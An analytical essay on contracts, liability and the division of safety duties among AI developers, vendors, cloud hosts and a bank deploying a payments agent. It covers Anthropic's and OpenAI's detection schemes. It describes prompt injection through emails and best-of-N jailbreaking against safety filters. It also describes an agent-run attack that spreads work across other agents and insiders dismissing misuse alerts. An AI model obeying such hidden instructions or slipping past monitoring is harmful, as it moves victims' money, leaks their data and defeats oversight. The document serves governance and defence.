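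Terms for newer products can require more of the business. OpenAI's Business Hub shows companies how they appear in ChatGPT and gives them their own chatbot, called a Business Agent. OpenAI revised the terms on 18 November 2026, days after the launch, after journalists asked about a broad waiver of legal claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that the waiver now covers claims arising from a business's own agent, including the use of customer data with it. One lawyer told Digiday that a business could still sue for money, though that might not be practical.

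Google's general terms, dated 22 May 2024, cover the consumer version of its Gemini model. Google supplies it "as is" and caps its liability at $200 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. A bank would normally sign a separate business contract, so these terms show only how Google treats individuals.

Large customers can negotiate, and the UK article suggests they ask for a higher cap and a right to leave without giving a reason. It adds that a higher cap helps only if the supplier has broken a promise.

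### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

On 9 November 2026 Dickinson Wright reported that one of the biggest builders of AI agents had updated its Commercial Terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The firm did not name the company, but it was very probably Meta. National Law Review quotes a clause from Meta's new Commercial Terms, due to take effect on 30 October, under which customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features and the resulting content. Anthropic's similarly named terms do not contain the phrase.

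The clause may never apply, because Meta had paused the new terms indefinitely by 23 November, according to Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (2026). The objections that led to the pause were about Meta's plan to collect material from its customers' websites, not about who pays for AI mistakes.

Even without the new clause, customers would still struggle to make Meta pay. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from an archive of online contracts, quotes Meta's terms of March 2024, in which customers agree to cover claims against Meta related to their services, actions or content. It also quotes a cap on Meta's liability of $100 or the past twelve months' payments, whichever is greater. Other Meta contracts have similar wording. The licence for its downloadable Llama models makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the models are appropriate. *Meta Updates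 Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Meta has also made people who put agents on Moltbook, its social network for AI agents, solely responsible for what those agents do or fail to do.

Such a clause is easiest to defend for Llama, because a business that downloads the model runs its own copy and decides where to use it. It is harder to defend for Meta's advertising tools. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, reports complaints from agencies that Meta's Advantage+ system added links, translations and AI-made images to ads without anyone opting in. Exverus, a media agency, took down live ads. If the agencies are right, the advertiser had not chosen the task, granted permission or seen the result in advance, so the usual reasons for holding a deployer responsible do not apply.

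### Air Canada and its chatbot

Contracts between firms do not settle what a deployer owes its own customers. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) summarises. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, but Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

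Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to give customers accurate information. The airline was liable even though the right information was elsewhere on the site.

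The tribunal deals mainly with small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Dickinson Wright predicts that American courts will reach the same result. The tribunal also based its finding on the airline's lack of reasonable care, so a deployer that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. The dispute was between a passenger and an airline, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a supplier owed the airline anything.

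The Air Canada case was an easy one for deployer responsibility. The airline knew its refund policy best, and it could have checked the chatbot's answers against that policy or stopped the chatbot from discussing refunds. The ruling gives weaker support for holding a deployer responsible for a fault it had no means of finding.

### Workday and its customers' job applicants

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be sued along with the businesses that use its product. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that score and rank job applicants. Applicants sued it, alleging that the tools discriminated by age, race, sex and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not the employer.

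A US article on Mondaq follows the case to June 2026. The federal court in California ruled early on that Workday could plausibly count as its customers' agent, because employers had handed over part of their hiring to its tools. The claims could therefore go ahead under the theory of disparate impact, which holds that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group, even without intent to discriminate. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 across the country to pursue the age claim together. In June 2026 it let significant parts of an amended case continue. It has also refused Workday an immediate appeal on a point about age discrimination.

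These rulings let the applicants try to prove that Workday's tools discriminated and that Workday was an agent, but none finds that either claim is true. The theory comes from anti-discrimination law, so it would not automatically help someone who lost money through a payments agent. It also may not reach vendors with a smaller role. The US article suggests that a program that only stores CVs would be treated differently from one that ranks applicants.

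The case suggests that a no-agency clause has limited value against outsiders. The court looked at what the software did, and a job applicant has not signed the vendor's contract. This is consistent with the rule that a program is only a tool, because the company that supplies the software may be a legal agent even though the software cannot be one.

Even if applicants win against a vendor, the customer may end up paying. The US article gives the example of an employer that pays $100,000 a year for a screening tool, with the vendor's liability capped at a year's fees. A discrimination claim brings legal costs, an official inquiry and an internal investigation, and the capped payment may cover only a small part of the total. The employer may also have agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims that the vendor's own technology helped to cause. A court could then hold the vendor liable to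 the applicants, and the vendor could recover the money from the employer. The article describes a common pattern in AI contracts, not Workday's own terms, and a court might decline to enforce the broadest indemnities.

### Failures the bank could not have prevented

The bank could probably have prevented the £60,000 theft without access to the model, but small changes to the case would make its position much weaker.

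Suppose the bank had switched on an approval step for new account numbers, but a fault in the vendor's code let the agent skip it. The bank made the right decision, but the product did not carry it out. A test before launch might have found the fault, but not if it appeared only when two invoices arrived at the same time.

Or suppose the bank tested the agent for a month and found that it obeyed a hidden instruction once in 10,000 emails. The developer then updates the model to make it better at following instructions, and the rate rises to one in 200. The bank's test results no longer apply, but the bank may not notice until odd payments accumulate in the log.

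A third kind of email might contain an instruction to include the customer's recent payments in the reply to the supplier, and the agent would then send confidential records to a stranger. Payment limits and holds would not stop this, because no payment would be involved. The bank could prevent it by blocking the agent from sending email, but only if the vendor had made that a separate setting and the bank had anticipated the danger.

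In each of these cases the bank may still be the right firm to refund the customer, who did nothing wrong and has no contract with anyone else in the chain. But the standard clauses give the bank little basis for then recovering the money from its suppliers.

To prevent such failures, the bank would need information from its suppliers more than extra settings. The US article on Mondaq argues that what a vendor has to disclose may matter as much as the cap on damages, and suggests that customers with high-risk systems ask for testing and validation documents. Notice of updates would be just as useful. A bank that knew a new model was coming could repeat its tests, or put every payment back under human approval for a week. A corner shop on standard terms has no realistic way to get that notice, and a clause making it solely responsible would hold it liable for changes nobody told it about.

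## The view that the seller of the finished product should answer for its suppliers

The vendor is the only firm in the payments case that has a contract with both the bank and the developer, so the bank can demand notice of updates from the vendor but not from the developer. People who hold this view would also have the vendor compensate the bank when the developer's model fails, and leave it to recover what it can from the developer.

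### One firm to turn to

The vendor chose the model, and could have picked a different one or decided that no model was reliable enough to edit account details. It charges the bank a single price for the agent and can include the cost of the risk in that price. The bank had no part in these decisions and may be unable to tell whether the model or the vendor's own code caused a fault. If the vendor answers for both, the bank can make a claim without finding out first. The vendor can investigate more easily because its product sent the request to the model and received the answer. A vendor that serves twenty banks can also test a new model once for all of them.

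This view extends an old rule of outsourcing, under which a supplier stays responsible for the subcontractors it selects. *Who's liable when AWS goes down?*, by the law firm Thorntons, describes this as the standard legal position and adds that most customers expect it. An article on Mondaq about agents that depend on other firms' models treats the model developer as another subcontractor. Outsourcing customers sometimes had the right to see a list of subcontractors and refuse a new one, but the supplier still had to answer for those the customer had approved.

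The rule is weaker when the customer chose the supplier. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a law firm's guide to hiring firms that build agents inside a customer's own systems, suggests that whoever can make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. If the bank had insisted on a particular developer against the vendor's advice, the vendor could fairly ask for relief when that model failed. Suppliers therefore have an incentive to shift risk to the customer, and Mayer Brown warns that they prefer to describe their choice of tools as a recommendation that the customer accepted.

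### The same argument over cloud computing

When software firms moved their products onto rented servers, some argued that a failure at the cloud host was like a power cut. According to the Mondaq article, they proposed to exclude cloud outages from their availability promises or to treat them as force majeure, an event beyond a firm's control that excuses it from meeting its contract. Others offered to pay customers only as much as they themselves recovered from the host. Customers replied that the software firm had chosen the host and built its product around it.

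Vendors gradually adapted to the risk by arranging spare capacity, planning for recovery, and buying insurance or raising prices. They eventually agreed with customers on who would handle what. In the meantime, many customers moved only the work that suited the available protections.

That settlement still has gaps. Sparke Helmore's *Enforcing force majeure in a SaaSy environment* notes that contracts for online software often count failures at third-party providers as force majeure. The cloud host Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells its services "as is", so a vendor that promises availability to its own customers may owe them money after an outage and recover nothing from Amazon. After AWS failed for 15 hours in October 2025, Coyer and Alafriz (2025) reported in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* that contracts and insurance offer little relief in such outages, partly because insurance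 policies often have a waiting period.

Spare capacity also helps less with a faulty model than with a failed server. A second copy of the model would make the same mistake, and a different model would need its own tests. The Mondaq article describes an agent that reads complaints and issues credits to customers. If the developer retunes the model, the agent may start giving credits to different people, but a promise about availability would not cover this because the agent keeps running.

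### Clauses that let a vendor answer for its suppliers

Several contract clauses help the vendor keep track of its suppliers and let the bank check that it does. The italicized text below paraphrases clauses that each side might sign.

A contract clause could require the vendor to list its material suppliers, so that the bank knows who is involved: *The vendor will name every firm whose failure could stop or change the agent, or that handles the bank's data, and will give 30 days' notice before adding one.* The 30-day period comes from *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), draft contract terms from the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies. The law firm Tucker Ellis would also give the customer a right to approve firms that handle the customer's data. The list would extend the bank's accountability horizon a step or two up the supply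 chain, though it might still leave out the evaluator that tested the model.

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. The vendor will put its duties on data, records and incident reports into its contracts with the developer and the cloud host. Without a flow-down clause, the vendor may owe the bank a report within 72 hours about an incident that the developer has no duty to disclose. The EU AI Act will require written agreements between makers of high-risk systems and many of their suppliers, but elsewhere the vendor has to persuade the developer to sign. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that the vendor exists.

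Notice of a model change is useful mainly if somebody then repeats the tests. *The vendor will tell the bank before it switches to a new model, rerun the agreed tests, and keep the agent on reduced permissions until it passes.* GSA's draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version for 30 days, or a minor one for 15, before retiring the old version.

One successful trial proves little, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. Mayer Brown therefore recommends setting a minimum score on an agreed set of test cases. If an updated model obeyed one in 200 instructions hidden in emails, rerunning the test with 1,000 such emails would produce about five failures on average, with a less than 1% chance of none. The test costs little to run, but the vendor needs to know when the model has been updated.

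Version pinning keeps a product on a named version of the model until the product's owner chooses to change it. *The vendor will not change the model version without the bank's agreement, and will return to the earlier version within a day if the new one fails.* CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* recommends pinning so that companies know which version they tested. The developer may still change the filters around a pinned model, though. The old version also keeps its known weaknesses, and a Mondaq guide to suppliers' interests reports that suppliers usually offer only limited support for old versions. Pinning therefore gives the bank time to test a replacement, but the bank will eventually need one.

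Access to logs lets the bank reconstruct what happened without relying on the vendor's account. *The vendor will give the bank a record of each action, the instructions behind it and the model version used, and will keep these records for a year after the contract ends.* The version number would show whether the £60,000 left before or after an update. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article sets a test of whether managers can show, within one business day of a serious incident, what changed, who was affected and which controls worked.

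Exit rights protect the bank if these measures are not enough. *If a new model fails the agreed tests, the bank may leave without penalty, recover prepaid fees, export its data in a standard format and get help moving the work.* Without its supplier records and approval rules, the bank will find it hard to leave even if the contract allows it. The bank should also check whether the next vendor uses the same model.

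### What vendors cannot get from developers

Vendors reply that developers will not give them what these clauses require. Vendors buy on standard terms, cannot see what went into a model's training, and may learn of an update at the same time as everyone else. BSA, a software industry body, complained in comments to GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers.

GSA's March 2026 draft terms for AI purchases show how far a very large customer could take this view. They would have made the contractor responsible for every upstream AI provider's compliance. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for a developer whose terms it had accepted with a click. The draft also said that the AI system must not refuse work because of the contractor's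 or developer's policies, so a vendor could have ended up promising the government something that the developer's usage policy forbade.

After heavy criticism, GSA published a second draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft replaced the blanket responsibility with four roles, for firms that develop the model, host it, adapt it or sell the finished service, and attached a separate flow-down clause to each. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) still objected that contractors would have to certify within 30 days whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules, information that developers typically do not give them. The coalition also pointed out that no available model can meet an absolute duty to be truthful.

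The coalition represents firms that sell to the government, so it would benefit from lighter duties, but both complaints are reasonable. The safe harbour it asked for is harder to accept. It would free a contractor from liability whenever the breach resulted from a developer's refusal to change its terms, disclose information or cooperate. The contractor would then have little reason to look for a more cooperative developer, and might do better with an uncooperative one. The customer would bear the risk without having chosen the developer.

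The final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, falls between the two positions. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors remain responsible for meeting the clause even when they do not control the model. However, the clause requires less of them. They must use best efforts to vet their subcontractors and must report a material breach within 72 hours of actually knowing about it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity replaced the earlier principles on truthfulness and bias. Even the US government, with its buying power, settled for a vendor that supervises its suppliers and reports problems rather than one that guarantees the model.

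Reed and colleagues object to holding one firm responsible for everything when no firm sees the whole system, and their objection applies to vendors as well as banks. It is a good reason not to treat every model error as the vendor's fault, but a weaker reason for refusing to compensate the customer, who usually sees even less. The Mondaq article on model dependence makes a similar distinction. A vendor's complaint may accurately describe its contract with the developer, but its contract with the customer is separate.

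### The $1.96 million gap

Suppose the vendor agrees to owe the bank up to $2 million if the agent fails, and has paid the developer $40,000 in fees over the past year. If the developer's standard terms cap its liability at a year's fees, the vendor's largest unrecovered loss on this contract is:

$2,000,000 − $40,000 = $1,960,000

The vendor would recover even the $40,000 only if it could show that the developer had broken a promise.

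The vendor can raise its price to cover the gap. If it expects a 1% chance each year of a full claim, the average cost is $19,600 a year for each bank. But Mayer Brown doubts that either side can estimate such risks well yet. One bad update could also affect every customer at once. With twenty banks on the same contract, the vendor could owe $40 million, more than a price based on the average year would cover, and recover only $40,000 because the cap applies to all its claims combined.

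Firms usually insure against rare, large losses. The Mondaq guide to suppliers' interests says insurers are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for a model's outputs. A $2 million ceiling should be easier to insure, though an insurer would still worry that a single update could lead to twenty claims. The bank should ask for proof of insurance, because a start-up with $300,000 in its account cannot pay a $2 million claim by itself.

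Testing reduces the risk itself. If better tests halved the chance of a full claim, they would save the vendor an average of $9,800 a year per bank, or $196,000 across all twenty. A vendor that has to pay for failures can therefore justify spending up to $196,000 a year on those tests. This is probably the best practical argument for vendor responsibility, because a single bank would have far less reason to pay for the same tests.

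The vendor can instead exclude failures of the model from its promise, or pay the bank only what it recovers from the developer, as some vendors tried to do with cloud outages. The bank then bears the $1.96 million. Many customers are already worse off. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) says that most technology contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid and exclude lost profits and lost data. The Mondaq article on model dependence accepts that a customer may keep some of the risk, provided the contract states this openly and gives the customer safeguards and a way out in return.

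A large bank might also negotiate rights directly with the developer, for example to audit it or to claim under an indemnity. That would narrow the gap, but few customers have the bargaining power to do this.

### Promises a vendor can keep

The same article separates the model's behaviour, which the vendor cannot guarantee, from the parts of the service the vendor controls: what the agent may do, how the vendor protects data and what records the agent leaves. In the payments case, the division might be as follows.

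| Subject | A promise the vendor can keep | A promise it cannot keep |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent has no means of changing account details | The model will never try to change them |
| Data | The vendor removes customers' names before it sends text to the model | The developer will never mishandle what it receives |
| Records | The log shows each action and the model version | The log shows why the model obeyed the email |
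| Updates | The vendor passes on any notice within a day | The developer will always give 30 days' notice |
| Accuracy | The agent passes an agreed test before each release | The model never errs |

Keeping the promise about permissions would have prevented the theft. The vendor can enforce it with ordinary code that rejects any attempt to edit an account number, whatever the model produces. If the agent changed the number anyway, the bank could claim for a broken promise without proving anything about how the model works. The vendor would have a defence if the bank itself had switched the permission on.

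## The view that firms should divide duties control by control

The vendor in the payments case can promise that its agent has no means of changing account details, but it can't promise that the model will never try. Supporters of dividing duties would apply the same reasoning to the whole supply chain. They would list the safety tasks, assign each one to a firm able to do it, and hold each firm to its own tasks.

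### The case for dividing duties

In the payments case, the developer controls the model, the vendor controls the product, and the bank controls its own use of the product. Under a contract that holds one firm responsible for everything, that firm pays for failures it cannot prevent. The vendor, for example, could lose $1.96 million this way. Dividing duties by task would make the developer pay part of that loss when the model caused it.

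Writing the division down also exposes tasks that nobody has taken on. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed could each assume that preventing harm was the next firm's job. If a table lists the task of spotting suspicious patterns with no name beside it, the firms can see the gap before launch. Unclear task division was also a problem in the security tests that AI laboratories contracted out in 2026.

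Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that when a task passes from one firm's system to another's, the evidence, review and sign-off do not automatically move with it. They expect responsibility to move with the work when the result is easy to verify and the law or the profession lets another firm take it on. Otherwise the original firm keeps the evidence and the review, whoever does the technical work. This theory is supported by illustrations from fields such as auditing and legal services and still needs testing, but it fits the bank well. The bank can hand log storage to a cloud host because it can open a few files to check that they are there. It cannot so easily hand over the judgement that a payment was fraudulent, which is hard to verify and which its regulator will expect it to defend.

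### A responsibility matrix for the payments agent

A responsibility matrix lists, for each safety task, which firm does it, which firm checks it and which firm is accountable for it. The firms in the payments case might agree on this one.

| Task | Does it | Checks it | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: train the model to ignore orders hidden in documents, and tell vendors how often it fails | Developer | Evaluator, with payment tools attached | Developer |
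| Filters: block inputs that look like an attack on the model | Developer | Vendor, with a set of test emails | Developer |
| Permissions: stop the agent from editing account details | Vendor | Bank, by trying to edit one | Vendor |
| Log storage: keep a record of each action and the email behind it | Cloud host, in the bank's account | Bank, by opening a monthly sample | Bank |
| Detection: look for suspicious patterns across many sessions | Developer | Bank, by planting harmless test cases | Developer |
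| Alert review: decide within four hours whether an alert is real | Bank | Vendor, which can see unanswered alerts | Bank |
| Shutdown: stop the agent | Bank | Vendor, in a drill twice a year | Bank |
| Notifying victims: tell customers whose money or data went astray | Bank | Vendor, by comparing the bank's list with its own log | Bank |

Each cell names one firm, even where "shared" would be accurate, because a firm that reads "shared" might assume that the other is doing the work. The firm that checks the work is never the one that did it.

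Log storage is the only task in which one firm does the work and another is accountable for it. The cloud host stores the logs, but the bank decides whether to record them. For example, AWS leaves logging off by default on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and tells customers that they must turn it on. A bank that forgot to do so would not find out until the day of the theft, when it needed the logs.

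In practice, both the bank and the vendor need a duty to shut down the agent. The bank can stop its own agent, but if the fault is in the product, nineteen other banks are still running it. The vendor therefore needs its own switch, and must use it when one bank reports a theft that could happen at the others.

The matrix is for dividing the loss among the firms and should not affect the customer who lost the money. The bank would refund the customer first and then use the matrix to work out what each firm owes. If the vendor had left the editing permission on by mistake, the vendor would pay. If the developer had told vendors that the model obeyed one hidden order in 10,000 but the evaluator measured one in 200, the developer would owe a share.

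The money would still have been lost if every firm had done its job, with the model failing as often as the developer had warned, the bank needing the editing permission it had asked for, and the filters meeting their agreed standard. Reed and colleagues' point about interaction applies here, because the matrix puts the fallible model and the powerful permission in different rows. The firms could add a ninth task, testing the assembled agent, and give it to the vendor. They would also need to agree who bears a loss that no row covers. Otherwise, the bank would still pay by default.

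### How published schemes divide the work

Cloud companies have used tables like this for years. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes the usual division, in which the host is responsible for security "of the cloud", meaning the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for security "in the cloud", meaning what it runs there.

Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI extends the formula to three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and people's use of the application. The division depends on what the customer bought. A company that runs its own model on rented machines handles most of the work, while a company that subscribes to a finished assistant leaves the platform and most of the application to Microsoft. The subscriber still has to train its staff and decide who may use the assistant for what.

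The model is a sensible starting point, but it divides duties between only two parties, the provider and the customer. If the vendor built its payments agent on Microsoft's platform, the vendor would be the customer, and the bank would need a second table to find its own duties. The model also doesn't specify who checks the work or what the penalty is for failing to do it.

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to the payments case. The first version, published in July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and assigns them among cloud hosts, model providers, application providers and other roles. It is far more thorough than eight rows, and a bank could use it to find tasks it had overlooked. But a firm can meet a control objective on paper without owing anything to the other firms in the chain. Someone still has to write the allocation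 into a contract and specify a consequence for failing to follow it.

The stronger party can also change who holds which duty. In 2026 AWS began requiring customers to turn on data retention before they could use some new models. Securosis, a security research firm, accepted that this setting was the customer's responsibility but objected that AWS had introduced it without warning, through a switch that applied to a whole account. A matrix should therefore state how much notice a change requires, so that customers have time to prepare for new duties.

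### Why Anthropic began keeping customers' conversations

That retention setting came from a dispute over detection, the hardest of the eight tasks to assign. Many business customers buy AI models with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer screens each request as it arrives and then discards it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its Mythos-class models, the most capable it sells, and required those customers to allow 30 days' storage. Anthropic's leadership had received an internal report in March on how retention could improve the company's safeguards.

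The reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

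1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If one account sends 300 near-copies of a harmful request, a filter that examines each request separately has to block all 300. A system that can compare stored requests would find the near-copies, which are suspicious even if every one failed.

Stolen passwords and access keys pose a similar difficulty, since a thief using a company's key may send requests that look ordinary individually. Attackers can also divide the work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September, where an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

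By default, none of Anthropic's staff could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. On Amazon's Bedrock, the data stayed with Amazon, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS staff to review flagged material.

Customers objected anyway. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes Anthropic's prediction that the policy would be "unpopular" and would endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced that it expected to serve its most advanced models safely without keeping business data, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

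Banks and law firms objected to who would do the review, not to review itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Adding a company that stores sensitive data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts, and many regulated firms must follow rules about who may read privileged or confidential material.

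### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded by splitting the task. On 1 September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers, and on 23 November it opened a public beta for eligible organisations. The system covers Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

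The 30-day requirement remains, but the customer can now keep the prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Anthropic's software examines the stored data in occasional 15-minute scans, according to Metz. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.

If the software finds something, it creates a record called a Safety Case. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* lists the kind of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts as its contents, but none of the conversation. The customer's security team reviews the transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also gets an alert, but cannot open the data behind it.

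This is a good example of giving each task to the firm able to do it. Anthropic sees attacks on many customers and knows what to look for. The bank's staff know whether a strange request came from an attacker or from the bank's own security testers, and they already have clearance to read the file. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with the design, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

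The division changes if the bank buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or from Google, because the cloud provider then operates the safeguards. The provider becomes responsible for detection, although a host normally sees little more than accounts and computing load. The firms would need a different matrix for the same model, and the bank should know which one applies before an incident.

EFS also has gaps in coverage. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests sent through the main programming interface but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents. A payments agent might use one of these. Anthropic also has not explained why 30 days is the right period, or how long a span of traffic the software considers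 together. An attacker who waits five weeks between steps would leave no complete record.

Anthropic deliberately left another gap by giving eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models until EFS was ready. On Bedrock, this was due to last until 31 December. Anthropic had argued that effective detection requires stored data, yet it exempted these customers from storage for several months. The exception is easier to defend for banks, which are unlikely to plan cyberattacks themselves, but a thief with a bank's credentials would have benefited from it.

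The bank may also need to prepare before it can read the evidence. According to Exame, the stored safety records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. A Safety Case identifies the transcript but does not contain it, so the bank may need its own readable log to look the transcript up. If the bank never turned logging on, its reviewers could have little more than the transcript's identifying number.

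Reviewing alerts also takes time. Suppose the bank runs 100,000 sessions a month and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000. At half an hour each, those 100 false alerts take 50 hours of staff time a month. Anthropic controls how sensitive the software is, but the bank pays the reviewers, which is a small version of the misalignment the matrix was supposed to fix. The customer's reports could help if Anthropic uses them to reduce false alarms.

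In the payments case, EFS would probably have helped very little. One edited account number looks nothing like weapons research, and a scan after the event would not recover the money. The alert might not reach the bank either. The developer's customer is the vendor, so by default a Safety Case would go to the vendor, a small software firm that may have no security team. Anthropic is working on support for products that other companies build on Claude. Until that exists, the vendor's contract with the bank should require the vendor to pass on any alert about the bank's agent by a set deadline.

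### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI gives much the same reasons, namely that people probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts, and that an agent may carry on after its user tells it to stop. The rollout began in September, as the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

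The table compares the two systems with Anthropic's original policy.

| | Anthropic, from June 2026 | Anthropic's EFS | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud host | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI using the customer's keys |
| Who runs detection | Anthropic or the cloud host | Anthropic or the cloud host | OpenAI |
| Which people can review a flagged case | Approved staff of Anthropic or the host | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
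| What the developer learns from an alert | The flagged conversation, if it holds the data | Limited data about the case | The category and severity |
| Who decides what happens next | The developer or host | The customer, at first | OpenAI, with a right of appeal |

The last row matters most. Under EFS, the customer gets the alert and decides how to respond. Under OpenAI's approach, OpenAI uses its limited signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary, and the customer may then share the underlying records to appeal. This works faster against a customer that does nothing. But OpenAI may restrict an innocent customer without having seen what the customer did, and the customer may have to share confidential files to show it did nothing wrong.

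Neither system is easy for outsiders to verify. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted at the time that nobody outside OpenAI could yet confirm that the software traced patterns without staff reading them, because a technical paper was still to come. OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model is processing them. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such tools, argues that cryptographic checks can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy. But the summary of his talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties, and in each of these cases someone may need to look at what happened.

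### When the customer ignores an alert, or is the attacker

Alert review passes the four-part test as long as the customer is honest and attentive. The bank can stop the agent, has access to the conversation and knows its own business. EFS gives the bank the job of reviewing alerts, and the bank stands to lose money if it does that job badly.

If the bank ignores the alert, the developer has to decide whether to suspend the account. But it knows only that its software flagged, say, possible stolen credentials, and it cannot tell a real theft from a false alarm. Anthropic's general terms allow but do not require a suspension if the company reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the usage policy. It is unclear whether an unanswered alert is enough for a reasonable belief.

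AWS has a simpler rule for Bedrock. If its systems detect a possible violation, it may email the customer for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer that does not respond. AWS can therefore act without proving misuse. EFS would be stronger with a similar rule and a fixed deadline for responding, perhaps four hours for suspected stolen credentials and two days for less urgent cases. The weakness of AWS's rule is that the message goes to the email address on the account, which may belong to someone who has left the company.

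A dishonest customer is harder to deal with. The alert would go to the people doing the harm, and they could mark it as a false alarm. They would also control the storage and the encryption keys, so they might be able to remove the evidence. Anthropic restricts EFS to eligible organisations, which should keep out most front companies, much as approval does for access tiers. But the misuser may be a single employee of an eligible organisation. If that employee works in the security team, the alert goes to the misuser's own team.

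The customer can reduce this risk by sending alerts to two departments, such as security and internal audit. For the worst cases, the developer needs a way to check alerts without unrestricted access to the bank's files. One option is an independent reviewer, chosen in advance and cleared by the bank, who may open a flagged transcript if the same account triggers several severe alerts and the bank dismisses them all. The reviewer would tell the developer only whether the alert was justified. Neither company has announced anything like this, and banks might resist it, but it would give the missing information to someone with no reason to hide it.

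### The Deployment Safety Board

Some decisions do not fit in any row because two firms each have a legitimate say in them. The clearest example is when to release a new model inside a partner's product. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to review powerful new models before either released them.

The arrangement failed in an early case. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times article by Kevin Roose that the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article was published,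 it confirmed that some tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

The test was apparently small, and nobody has shown that it caused serious harm, but it exposed a weakness in the board's oversight. Microsoft could give the public access to the model without the board's consent, and the board learned of the test from its effects. Approval after the fact also taught both companies that they could skip the review without consequences.

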